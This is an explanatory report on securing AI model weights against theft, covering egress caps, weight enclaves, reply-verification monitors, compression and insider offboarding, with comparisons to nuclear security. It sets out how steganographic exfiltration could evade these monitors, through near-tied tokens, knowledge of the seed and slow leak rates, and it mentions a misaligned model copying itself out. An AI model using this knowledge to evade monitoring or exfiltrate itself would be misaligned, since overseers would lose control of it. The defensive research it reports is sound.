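Engineers might also tie the model to physical hardware. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes methods ranging from encrypted weight files that only approved chips can unlock to chips with a single model built permanently into the transistors. Taalas, which makes chips of the second kind, reports speeds of about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times what a general-purpose AI chip achieves. A thief would have to carry such a chip out through a door and would leave an empty socket behind, so two of the five conditions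 hold again. But the weights have to exist as ordinary files before anyone can build them into a chip, and both the developer and the manufacturer need those files. Built-in weights would therefore help most at sites that only run a model and would not reduce the risk at the site that trained it.

### What work on nuclear lessons for AI proposes

Writers on AI policy often draw on nuclear precedents, mostly treaties, inspectors and regulators. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and practice. They cover early attempts to control the technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The review does not mention exit checks. The nearest idea is to control advanced chips as governments control nuclear material, and Hatz cites a warning from that literature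 that the release of trained weights "lacks a direct nuclear parallel".

This is only weak evidence that nobody has proposed exit checks. Hatz's example search terms include "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation", but not "physical protection" or "material control", the terms specialists would use for searching staff at the gate. Hatz also argues that a failed comparison can be useful, because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself informative. The comparison with exit checks fails in this way for theft over a network, though less so for drives that staff carry out.

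The nuclear model fits chips better than it fits weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares chip registries to nuclear material accounting, and the monitoring of data centres' power use to the environmental samples that IAEA inspectors take. Inspectors can count chips and notice when one is missing, even though chips give off no radiation. The paper lists the copying of weights as one limit of the comparison, because copying faces no physical constraints like those on moving nuclear material.

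*Superintelligence Strategy* points to the vetting, continuous monitoring and reliability programmes for staff who know nuclear secrets. It recommends enough security to resist well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but considers protection against a superpower implausible. Vetting has an advantage over a search because it focuses on the person rather than the route, so it applies equally to someone who would carry the weights out and someone who would send them electronically.

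Specialists in nuclear security and AI developers have begun to meet, but the 2025 discussions that Case Lackner and Kara summarise were about whether criminals could use AI to plan a theft from a nuclear site or to sabotage one. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body that funded those discussions, notes in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that the nuclear field benefits from "inherent physical barriers". Neither publication discusses what AI companies could learn from nuclear guards about monitoring their own exits. Case Lackner and Kara say the two communities had previously had little contact, which may be part of the reason.

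NIST has an optional control for checking at the perimeter whether information is being removed. The SL5 draft leaves it out, but SPARTA, a catalogue of protections for spacecraft, includes it as *PE-3(2)*. Each organisation decides how often to carry out the checks. Because they take place at the physical perimeter, they, like any search at a door, miss digital transfers.

A regulator could make such checks compulsory. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American systems for enforcing security rules, including the regulation of nuclear power plants, and considers how a similar system might work for AI. It leaves the detailed security controls to whoever sets up the system, but it compares rules that prescribe a specific measure with rules that prescribe a result. Rules of the first kind are clear and easy to enforce, but they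 can encourage box-ticking and may not suit the site. The paper gives the example of a university building that contains dangerous chemicals, where controlling access to the building would probably work better than fencing off a large part of the campus. A rule that required AI companies to search everyone at the door could fail in a similar way, because a company might comply fully while an employee at home sent out the weights.

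## Limiting and monitoring what leaves over the network

An employee who sends out weights from home never passes a guard, but the files still have to leave the company's network through equipment that the company controls, so the company can place an exit monitor there. It can set an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a system in a given time. It can also install a detector that examines outgoing traffic and raises an alarm.

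A cap of 10 GB a day limits a week's losses to 70 GB even if nobody suspects a theft, but it doesn't identify the thief, and it also slows legitimate traffic. A detector may expose a thief on the first day, but it doesn't limit the loss if it misses the transfer. The two work well together because a cap makes the theft take longer, which gives the detector more chances to catch it.

### How long a cap delays a theft

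Under a cap, the time needed to send out a model is

time = size ÷ (compression factor × permitted daily flow)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. Under a cap of 10 GB a day, sending 1 TB takes 100 days, or 10 days if the thief can shrink the file tenfold. The table gives times for 1 TB under three caps. The middle column assumes the thief rounds 16-bit weights to four bits.

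| Permitted daily flow | No compression | Fourfold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | 10 days | 2.5 days | 1 day |
| 10 GB | 100 days | 25 days | 10 days |
| 1 GB | 1,000 days | 250 days | 100 days |

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) reported that weights are far more compressible than earlier work had assumed. A company should therefore assume a high compression factor when it sets its cap on outbound data. For the theft of a 1 TB model to take 100 days even after tenfold compression, the cap can be no higher than 1 GB a day.

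Delay helps only if someone may notice the theft in the meantime. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection each day, so the thief's odds worsen with every extra day, as they do with repeated trips past a doorway monitor. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a 100-day transfer succeeds 37% of the time and a 10-day transfer 90%. They also examined ways to make weights harder to compress or find on a server, and a watermark for tracing stolen copies. They favoured the watermark because it requires few resources and is fairly robust.

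The cap can't be lower than the traffic the company needs to send. Companies that sell access to a model often let hundreds of gigabytes a day leave their data centres, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. Ten million such users would receive 300 GB a day. A cap at that level would let 1 TB out in a little over three days, or in eight hours after tenfold compression. Companies that also send images, speech and video would need a much higher cap. Caps are therefore most useful for systems with few outside users.

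The limit also has to cover the total flow out of a site. If an intruder controls thousands of servers, a modest allowance for each one adds up to a fast transfer.

### Anthropic's egress controls

In May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced egress controls, which limit the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its model weights. It was releasing Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its name for a stricter set of safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the egress controls "preliminary". They were among more than 100 new security controls, and Anthropic considered them more unusual and experimental than the others it highlighted, many of which follow established practice elsewhere.

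The controls limit outbound traffic and help detect theft. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the accompanying announcement, explains that unusual use of bandwidth can reveal a possible theft, and that security systems can then block the traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until even an intruder who had compromised much else would find it very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed. That wording implies that the limits were not yet low enough in 2025. Neither document gives the permitted rate, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take. To set any limit, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which had already improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions.

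Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to protect the weights from "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process them. It excludes insiders working for a state, as well as people who have lasting access or can request it for a limited time. A cap on outbound data would still slow these people down. For employees who need the weights, Anthropic relies on a separate control. They must sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission expires automatically.

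The controls are probably still in force. Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective from July) to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections, though the specifics may change. The policy recommends security at about RAND's SL4 for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following that recommendation unilaterally.

In 2025 Anthropic regarded egress limits as preparation for a possible move to air-gapped networks. In a May 2026 update to its public safety roadmap, it said it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, however, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under air-gapped conditions and was running workloads there to measure the lost productivity. It planned to put systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future". The project had not concentrated on the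 physical security to go with this, which would matter more after such a move because a thief without a network route has to carry the data out.

### Weight enclaves and a cap in hardware

The SL5 draft takes the cap further. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in isolated networks called weight enclaves, each confined to a single site. Systems that train, run or examine the model directly would be inside an enclave and could execute only approved, signed code. Other research would take place outside.

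Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits the outgoing flow of data. An administrator might lift a software limit remotely, but changing a hardware limit presumably requires physical access to the device, which is in a room where nobody may work alone. Thiergart and colleagues also ask for traffic monitoring, but they want the limit to hold even if every other measure fails. They give no figure, and tell each organisation to choose one based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

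The design works only if the weights are, in the draft's words, "substantially larger" than the output that has to cross the boundary. Otherwise the organisation needs other controls. Suppose an enclave holds a 2 TB model and sends out 100 million tokens of text a day, at about four bytes each. A cap at that level, 0.4 GB a day, would delay a theft by 5,000 days, or 500 after tenfold compression. If the same model produces 100 billion tokens a day of training material for other models, the cap has to rise to 400 GB a day and delays the theft by five days at most. The condition also fails for small models, since a 10 GB model could leave through the 0.4 GB cap in 25 days.

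A lab can meet the condition by reducing the output. Thiergart and colleagues suggest putting systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its replies, and sending out summaries of results. The strongest model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, for weaker models outside the enclave to run.

The draft also treats AI models as possible insider threats, since a misaligned model might try to copy itself out. A model can't be physically searched, but a cap on data leaving the enclave limits it as much as it limits an employee.

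If larger transfers leave on encrypted drives, a physical exit has to be guarded again. One 2 TB drive holds as much as a link capped at 10 GB a day could carry in 200 days. A company that trains one model at several sites could need many such drives, because the computers at those sites normally exchange large updates over fast links. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could exchange updates once a day on physical media, but they leave open whether training at several sites would be practical under this rule.

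### Checking replies by recomputing them

A company that serves millions of customers has to let replies to them leave its network, so it needs some way of inspecting those replies. An intruder who controls a server could hide stolen data in replies that read normally, a practice called steganography. Filters that look for strange text would probably miss the hidden data.

The system proposed by Rinberg and colleagues relies on a model's output being largely reproducible. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. A second server with the same weights, prompt and seed should pick the same token.

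1. A gateway logs every prompt, reply and seed.
2. A separate verification server, running trusted code, recomputes a random sample of the logged replies.
3. It scores each token by how likely an honest server would have been to produce it.
4. If the differences exceed a set limit, the security team investigates.

Checking a reply is faster than writing it because the verification server can process all the existing tokens in one pass, whereas the first server had to produce them one by one. For short texts, checking is roughly three to five times as fast.

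Honest servers sometimes produce different tokens from the same input, because computers round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one is chosen. In the experiments, this happened at about 2% of tokens.

These near-ties are the main place left to hide data. If the check accepts any of *k* tokens at a position, the choice among them can convey at most log₂ *k* bits, which is zero for one token, one bit for two, and almost 17 bits for a free choice among 100,000. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, the average is 0.02 bits per token, and sending 1 TB (8 × 10¹² bits) would take 400 trillion tokens. This calculation also assumes, among other things, that the recipient does not know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues warn that an intruder might find prompts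 that produce more near-ties.

Tests of the method used four openly available models of 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, with 500 prompts from real conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, an intruder who used only tokens the check would accept could use less than 0.5% of the replies' capacity, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. With 1,000 GB of traffic a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

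The check therefore works much like a cap of 5 GB a day on stolen data, while customers still receive all 1,000 GB. Like any cap, it is weaker against compressed weights. Compressing them tenfold would cut the time needed to steal them from 200 days to 20.

The false alarm rate is less clear. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, a hundred times lower. If the rate applies to individual tokens, as the design suggests, checking one million honestly generated tokens would flag up to 10,000 by the first figure and 100 by the second. The higher number would be too many to investigate individually. Rinberg and colleagues leave each company to decide how to combine flags from many tokens before acting.

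The verification server can check a random sample of replies instead of all of them. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, however many replies the service sends. The intruder must not be able to predict which replies the server will check, because they could then hide the data in the others.

The logs must also be complete and protected against tampering, and the intruder must not control the seeds. The verification server must be trustworthy and must not become another route for stealing the weights. It needs to send out little more than its verdicts, so its outbound traffic could be capped very low. An employee who can alter both the main servers and the verification server could defeat the system, which is a reason to have separate teams run them.

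Anthropic, where one of the five researchers works, has built a prototype version of this check. According to its October 2026 update, the prototype runs on production traffic and confirms that replies came from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic so that it can detect later changes. The signatures have already revealed one very rare, harmless fault. The update gives no detection or false alarm rates for the prototype.

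### Adding up weak evidence

A patient intruder might alter so few tokens that no single reply looks suspicious. Lowering the alarm threshold would not solve this, because a test run millions of times will eventually go off by chance. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) therefore built a monitor that accumulates evidence over many replies.

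It looks for replies containing a mismatch where the leading tokens were not nearly tied, since rounding does not easily explain those. Counting replies with any mismatch would be nearly useless, because between 41% and 87% of replies in harmless traffic contained at least one, depending on the model.

The evidence starts at 1. After each reply, the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the reply contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise. The number *q* is a cautious estimate, based on trusted traffic, of how often harmless replies contain such a mismatch. The stake λ determines how strongly each reply counts, and the monitor sets it using only earlier replies.

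Suppose *q* is 0.1 and λ is 5. A suspicious reply multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and any other reply halves it. If 10% of replies are suspicious, the share expected in harmless traffic, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. If an intruder raises the share to 40%, the evidence typically grows by about 30% per reply and passes 200 after about 20 replies.

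The alarm goes off at 200. A quantity that starts at 1, cannot become negative and does not grow on average has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200. If the chance were higher, its average would have to exceed 1. Another 0.5% allows for the possibility that the estimate of *q* was too low, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long monitoring continues. The actual monitor tracks seven versions of the evidence, with stricter and looser definitions of a suspicious mismatch, and averages them.

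Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and simulated 1,000 streams of 250 replies for each attack. Against an intruder who did not know the seed, the monitor raised an alarm in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model, and it raised no false alarms in harmless streams. For comparison, the team applied the token test from the 2025 study and raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. That rule missed all of these attacks and raised a false alarm in every harmless stream. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2025 study, which left open how to combine results over time.

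An intruder who knows the seed can make the altered tokens look more like rounding differences. The table gives the share of streams in which the monitor detected this attack within 250 replies, at three leak rates. The lowest rates were between 0.007 and 0.010 bits per token, and the highest between 0.030 and 0.047.

| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 46% | 100% |
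| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The failures occurred mainly in the last two models, which use only some of their parts for each token. Their harmless traffic contained more mismatches that were hard to explain by near-ties, so the intruder's mismatches stood out less. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that small rounding differences can change which parts a model uses, but four models are too few to show that the architecture is responsible.

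These undetected leaks are slow. At 0.03 bits per token, sending 1 TB takes about 270 trillion tokens. If a service generated a trillion tokens a day and the intruder controlled all its servers, that would take about nine months, or just under one month if the data were first compressed tenfold. Small secrets are harder to protect. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into fewer than 9,000 tokens, so a company that encrypts its weights should, as far as it can, keep the key off servers that send replies to the public.

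### How the monitor compares with a radiation alarm

Like the instruments at a nuclear site, the reply monitor has to separate a weak signal from a background that varies by chance.

| | Doorway monitor | Reply monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Natural radiation | Rounding mismatches, in 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens |
| Alarm threshold | Usually 4 to 10 standard deviations above background | Evidence of 200, starting from 1 |
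| False alarms | About one in 16,000 passes at four standard deviations | At most a 1% chance over unlimited monitoring |
| Leak or source with about an even chance of detection | Half a gram of plutonium in one pass | 0.018 bits per token over 250 replies, for Llama-3.2-3B |

A higher background makes both radiation detectors and reply monitors less sensitive. The reply monitor always detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token from Qwen3-32B, but never detected a slightly faster leak from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had a higher background. A company might therefore improve detection by making its servers' arithmetic more consistent, much as a nuclear plant might move a detector away from a source of background radiation.

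The doorway monitor has a fixed chance of a false alarm at each pass, so the chance of at least one reaches 63% after 16,000 innocent passes. For the reply monitor, the total chance of a false alarm stays below 1%. That suits a system in which an alarm may mean shutting down servers, whereas a guard at a door can ask the person to walk through again.

The background also has to stay the same, or the company has to measure it again, as a doorway monitor does every few minutes. The reply monitor's 1% guarantee holds only for the model, software and mix of prompts the company calibrated it on. AI companies change all three often, and customers can change the mix of prompts without warning.

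Longer monitoring should reveal weaker leaks, just as a longer count reveals weaker sources of radiation, provided the leaks raise the rate of mismatches above normal. An intruder who matched the normal rate exactly would leave no excess to detect. Someone stealing plutonium can't do this, because plutonium always adds to the background radiation.

### Shrinking the legitimate traffic

Compression can help the defender too. If a company compresses its legitimate replies before they cross the boundary, it can lower the cap without turning customers away. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (April 2026), Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues measured how far text written by AI models can be compressed. Ordinary file compression reduces most text to about a third of its size. A small language model can do better because it predicts which words are likely to come next, and likely words can be encoded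 in fewer bits. The receiver runs the same model to restore the text. This could happen outside the protected area, because the small model is less valuable than the one inside.

The table applies rough ratios from the study to a service that sends out 10 GB of text a day. The last two columns show how long stealing a 1 TB model would take if the company caps outgoing data at the reduced flow.

| Treatment of replies | Daily flow | Theft without compression | Theft with tenfold compression |
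|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 GB | 100 days | 10 days |
| Ordinary file compression | 3.3 GB | 300 days | 30 days |
| Compression with a language model | 1 GB | 1,000 days | 100 days |
| Shorter rewrite, then compression | 0.3 GB | 3,300 days | 330 days |

If both sides achieve tenfold compression, the gains cancel out and the theft takes 100 days again. The first two compression methods restore the reply exactly. The last changes the wording, but this did not reduce accuracy on one coding test and one mathematics test. Every method requires extra computation.

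In a more extreme method, a small model drafts an answer, asks a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and then revises the draft. Only the stronger model's ten answers have to cross the boundary, and together they are between 0.06% and 0.4% of the size of a full reply. Of the problems that the small model had originally failed and the stronger model had solved, the small model then correctly answered 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

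Much of that gain did not come from the stronger model. When the small model answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on several tests and better on problems from a mathematics competition, solving 10.8% against 6.9%. The ten answers evidently carry much less of the stronger model's ability than the headline figures suggest. The more modest methods look more dependable for setting caps.

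### Carried drives and approved transfers

Network controls apply only to data that crosses the network. An employee who copies the weights to a drive inside the boundary and walks out uses none of the permitted outbound traffic, so the company still needs device searches. Brown et al. and Rinberg et al. both exclude physical theft from their analyses and consider an intruder who has taken over a server that handles customer requests.

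Employees' data transfers are harder to check than a model's replies. A verification server can recompute a reply because it has the prompt, the weights and the seed, but it has no comparable way to check the code, logs and partly trained models that researchers move every day. For that traffic, a company has to depend on caps, access approvals and the looser judgement of whether a transfer looks unusual.

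Some large transfers are also legitimate. A developer has to copy a new model from the site where it was trained to the data centres that run it, some of which may belong to other companies, and will want backups. At 10 GB a day, moving a 1 TB model would take 100 days, so a company with such a cap will either make exceptions or ship the model on drives. An insider authorised to arrange these transfers could send one to the wrong place without exceeding any limit. Anthropic's 2025 report listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. Anthropic also requires outside partners that deploy its models to have equivalent security controls, because each new copy has its own network boundary.

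A company could treat each approved transfer like a shipment from a nuclear plant, with a schedule, a named destination and two people to authorise it. It could also encrypt the file so that only the intended site has the key to open it. The fewer transfers it makes, the easier it is to examine each one. Staff can question every request if weights move once a month, but if they move every hour, the company will probably automate approval and then have to protect the approval system.

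## Monitoring staff before and after they resign

A company has to examine employees' conduct as well as its network traffic to guard against theft by those authorised to move model weights. Many employers do this mainly when someone leaves, which makes some sense because employees who steal documents or code often do it in their last weeks. But employees choose when to resign, so if the review starts only then, they can take the weights beforehand.

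### Offboarding step by step

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list what an AI company should do when someone leaves. *A Pattern for Increased Monitoring for Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, Hanley and Mundie, 2012) describes how a company's departments should divide the work. The rough sequence below combines advice from both sources with common practice.

1. **Notice.** The personnel department tells the IT staff, and whoever is responsible for the sensitive data, that the person is leaving and when.
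2. **Narrowed access.** Managers remove every permission the person does not need to finish and hand over their work. Before a dismissal, they usually do this before telling the person.
3. **Review of past activity.** IT staff search the logs for large downloads, uploads to private accounts and messages to competitors.
4. **Devices.** The person returns laptops, phones, drives and security keys. Staff check them against the inventory, and may examine the disks for copied files or traces of an unfamiliar drive.
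5. **Accounts and keys.** On the last day, IT staff close the person's accounts, cancel the entry badge and replace any shared passwords or encryption keys the person knew.
6. **Exit interview.** The employer raises anything suspicious, and asks the person to confirm that no company data remains in private accounts.
7. **Continuing duties.** The employer reminds the person of confidentiality agreements that outlast the job.

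Closing accounts prevents later thefts if the list of accounts is complete. Engineers often create credentials for automated programs, and these may keep working after the engineer's own account has closed. The exit interview depends on the employee's honesty, since an employer usually can't check whether they have emptied a private account.

Moore and colleagues designed their procedure for people who keep working until their last day. An employer could instead send people home as soon as they resign. This would prevent thefts during the notice period, but it would do nothing about copies they had already made, and the employer would lose the chance to have them hand over their work.

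### What the CERT studies found

CERT, a research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, began collecting cases of insider crime in the United States in 2001. A 2012 report by Moore and colleagues examined 48 cases of stolen intellectual property, such as source code and business plans. Well over half of the insiders stole at least some of it within 30 days of leaving.

Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013), in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, then examined the date of each insider's last theft. They started with 93 cases. In 45, the events had not happened in the required order or the file did not record the order, and another 22 lacked exact dates, which left 26. To these they fitted a geometric distribution. Counting back from the departure, it gives each day about a 2% chance of being the day of the last theft, if no later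 day was. The share of last thefts in the final *d* days is then

1 − (1 − 0.0205)<sup>*d*</sup>

| Days before departure | Share of last thefts |
|---|---|
| 14 | 25% |
| 30 | 46% |
| 60 | 71% |
| 90 | 84% |
| 130 | 93% |

The 2013 study gives about 70% for 60 days, and reports that extending a review beyond about 130 days adds little.

The 70% figure is the share of thieves whose last theft falls within the reviewed period, although the study's abstract presents it as the share a review would catch. A reviewer would still have to recognise the theft. If reviewers recognised half of the thefts they saw, a 60-day review would detect only 35% of these thieves. Moore and colleagues left the problem of telling theft from ordinary work to later research. They also acknowledged that the fitted curve differed significantly from the data. With 26 cases, sampling error alone means the true share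 could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

The selection of cases matters even more. The 2013 study included only people who stole before leaving and whose employers discovered it afterwards, so it cannot show how many thieves never resign. It also excluded espionage involving government secrets, and a spy has good reason to stay in the job. Most of the evidence comes from prosecutions, which are a minority of cases, and none of it covers thefts that nobody noticed. *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) cites a survey in which organisations had handled 72% of insider incidents internally, without police or legal action.

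The cases are also old. Among the 50 that Hanley and colleagues analysed, 30% involved work email, 30% removable media such as USB drives, and 28% remote access to the network, so even a perfect search for removable media would have missed most of these thefts. These percentages probably don't apply to weight theft, because emailing 2 TB in 25 MB attachments would take 80,000 messages. The timing of the thefts may be more applicable, at least for employees who want to take something to their next job.

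Newer evidence is weaker. According to BetaNews' *12 percent of employees take IP with them when leaving a job* (2022), the security company DTEX concluded from hundreds of its investigations that 12% of departing employees take sensitive intellectual property. DTEX sells monitoring software, and the people it investigates may not be typical of everyone who leaves a job. The figure still suggests that taking something is common, even if stealing a company's most valuable files is rare.

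### Why a check that starts at notice is late

The periods in the table count back from the last day of work, not from the day of resignation. American employees customarily give two weeks' notice, so an employer that started monitoring at resignation and did not review earlier records would cover only 14 days, or about 25% of last thefts. To cover 60 days, it would also have to examine records from the 46 days before the resignation. Most of the benefit therefore depends on logs that the company was already keeping and that the employee could not alter.

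The 2012 report illustrates the problem with a fictional programmer who downloads his employer's source code piece by piece over six months and resigns soon after taking the last major part. A review of the last 30 days would find only that download. Some colleagues noticed his unusual activity earlier, but thought he was a workaholic and did not report it.

A thief who knows that the company reviews the last 60 days of activity can copy the files and wait more than 60 days before resigning. Keeping logs for years makes this harder and is affordable, because computers record activity automatically. Having people read the logs is expensive, so a company might examine the last two months for most leavers and several years for the few who could read the weights.

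Some employers may learn of a resignation before the employee submits it. DTEX reported a 20% rise in employees researching and writing resignation letters, which suggests that monitoring software can detect this activity. Acting on it would give the company a few extra days or weeks, but would also mean investigating people for thinking about changing jobs. A careful thief could avoid detection by writing the letter at home.

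Even a review that finds the theft may come too late to prevent harm. Moore and colleagues assume that most of the damage happens after the employee leaves, for instance when they use stolen code at a new company, in which case an employer that finds the theft during the notice period can still act. That assumption is reasonable for source code that someone wants to build a product from, but a foreign government that receives a working model can use it the same day.

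A look-back can still show which model someone copied, when, through whose account and where the copy went. The company can then close the route, check whether anyone else used it, warn the authorities and preserve evidence for a court. If the files went only as far as a company laptop, the company may get them back before anyone copies them again. The records can also clear people quickly, since someone who never had permission to read the weights is an unlikely suspect.

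### Most people a review flags are innocent

Suppose that 450 people leave a company in a year and that one of them has stolen weights. The review flags 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 5% of innocent people. It will then flag

- 449 × 0.05, or about 22 innocent people
- 1 × 0.9, or 0.9 thieves on average

Only 0.9 of about 23.4 flags, or 4%, are correct. The review is quite good for a test of this kind, but a flagged person is still almost certainly innocent because innocent leavers far outnumber thieves. A clean result lowers the chance that a given leaver is the thief from 1 in 450 to about 1 in 4,300.

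The table shows how the result changes with a stricter test, and with a more common offence.

| Situation among 450 leavers | Innocent people flagged | Guilty people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight thief, 5% false alarms | 22 | 0.9 | 4% |
| One weight thief, 0.5% false alarms | 2 | 0.9 | 29% |
| 54 people who took something sensitive (12%), 5% false alarms | 20 | 49 | 71% |

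The last row uses DTEX's figure. If a vendor counted everyone who kept a confidential presentation, it could truthfully report that most of its alerts were right even though almost all its alerts about stolen weights were wrong. A buyer should therefore ask what the alerts were about.

A second check helps, as it does at a nuclear exit. The company might ask the person's manager whether a large download was part of an assigned task. If this clears 95% of the innocent people but leaves 90% of thieves under suspicion, an average of about 1.1 innocent people and 0.8 thieves remain, so 42% of the remaining suspicions are correct. This assumes that the two checks fail independently, which they would not if the manager only looked at the same download and found it equally odd.

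### Continuous monitoring and narrower access

A company that monitors staff throughout their employment does not have to rely on the resignation date. AI Frontiers' article on protecting advanced AI describes how the US National Security Agency (NSA) did this after Edward Snowden's leaks. Anne Neuberger, then the NSA's chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to recognise that "trusted insiders could pose real threats". The NSA monitored staff for abnormal behaviour, ran independent audits, and required two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks.

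Behavioural monitoring software usually learns what is normal for each person or role and raises an alarm when someone deviates from it. If an engineer reads an average of 40 GB of files a day, with a standard deviation of 10 GB, a day at 80 GB is four standard deviations above normal. Radiation alarms use similar arithmetic, but natural background radiation is much more stable than people's work. Everyone's activity may double before a product launch, and a patient thief can raise their own activity slowly until the software treats it as normal.

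Insiders steal the same information that they use in their normal work, according to a chapter on the CERT research that InformIT published online. Theft by staff who use the weights every day can therefore be very hard to distinguish from legitimate access.

Nuclear sites face the same problem. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, review how AI might help to detect insiders at these sites. They describe six kinds of system.

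- Identity systems compare faces and documents with trusted records.
- Trustworthiness systems look for warning signs in a person's background records.
- Behaviour systems watch for unusual movements, network activity or communications.
- Impairment systems detect fatigue, alcohol or drugs.
- Access and patrol systems screen people at checkpoints and watch the site.
- Material accounting systems look for odd transactions in the records of nuclear stock.

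AI can process far more data than human reviewers, and can combine weak signs from several systems around the clock. But Baweja and colleagues warn that examples to train it on are extremely scarce, because few insider incidents are known. Developers have to test the software on substitutes for real cases, and good results on these may not carry over to real thieves. An AI company would have even fewer examples, because no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025. No company could therefore currently verify the 90% in the example above for its own staff.

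Continuous monitoring also makes false alarms a bigger problem, because it tests everyone every day. A company that loses 450 people a year might employ 4,500. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag 225 innocent people each day. To have only one false alarm per five-day week, the company would need a rate of 1 in 22,500, close to that of a doorway monitor at a nuclear site. If it closely monitored only 50 people who could read the weights directly, a rate of 1 in 250 would be enough. Giving fewer people access therefore makes monitoring more practical and also reduces the number of potential thieves.

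Companies can also reduce how long each person has access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend "just-in-time" permissions for administrators. Like Anthropic's, these permissions require a reason and expire automatically. An engineer with continuous access for two years could copy the files at any time in 17,520 hours. Ten approved four-hour sessions would reduce that to 40 hours, and a reviewer could compare each session with the reason given for it. Time limits are not enough on their own, because 2 TB takes less than three minutes to copy at 100 Gbit/s. They work best with software that lets the engineer use the model without copying it.

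These measures apply to all staff, whether they resign next month or stay for ten years. They also make offboarding easier, because a departing employee whose permissions have already expired has little access left to revoke.

### Sensitivity levels for staff

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would give every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for basic corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. The level determines how thoroughly the company vets and monitors the person, and what the person must agree to.

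| Level | What staff agree to |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Also reporting foreign contacts and accepting limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also giving notice of travel and following two-person approval rules |
| SenL-5 | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after the job ends |

All staff would complete a questionnaire modelled on the one for US government security clearances. At the top two levels, the company would also interview the person and their references. At the lowest levels, monitoring would consist of periodic criminal-record checks and account audits. At SenL-5, it would be intensive and cover the person's use of the isolated systems. If the company saw signs of risk, it could suspend the person's access without waiting for them to resign.

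The company would screen staff again every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. If a foreign intelligence service recruited a custodian a month after a screening, it could have a year before the next one, so monitoring and two-person approval have to cover that period.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a leading intelligence agency. They suggest that AI companies may need classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. The US government has begun to move in this direction. According to Just Security, an online publication on national security law, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 directed defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed help with vetting staff among the possible forms of support.

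### Trust, whistleblowing and privacy

The 22 innocent people in the example may have to explain themselves to security staff, and rumours may reach their colleagues or next employers. Baweja and colleagues list damage to reputation and employment among the harms of false alarms. They also warn that people tend to trust AI systems even when the output is wrong, and that many systems can't explain their results. They therefore argue that AI should only support human decisions, and that operators must be able to explain any decision that affects someone's livelihood.

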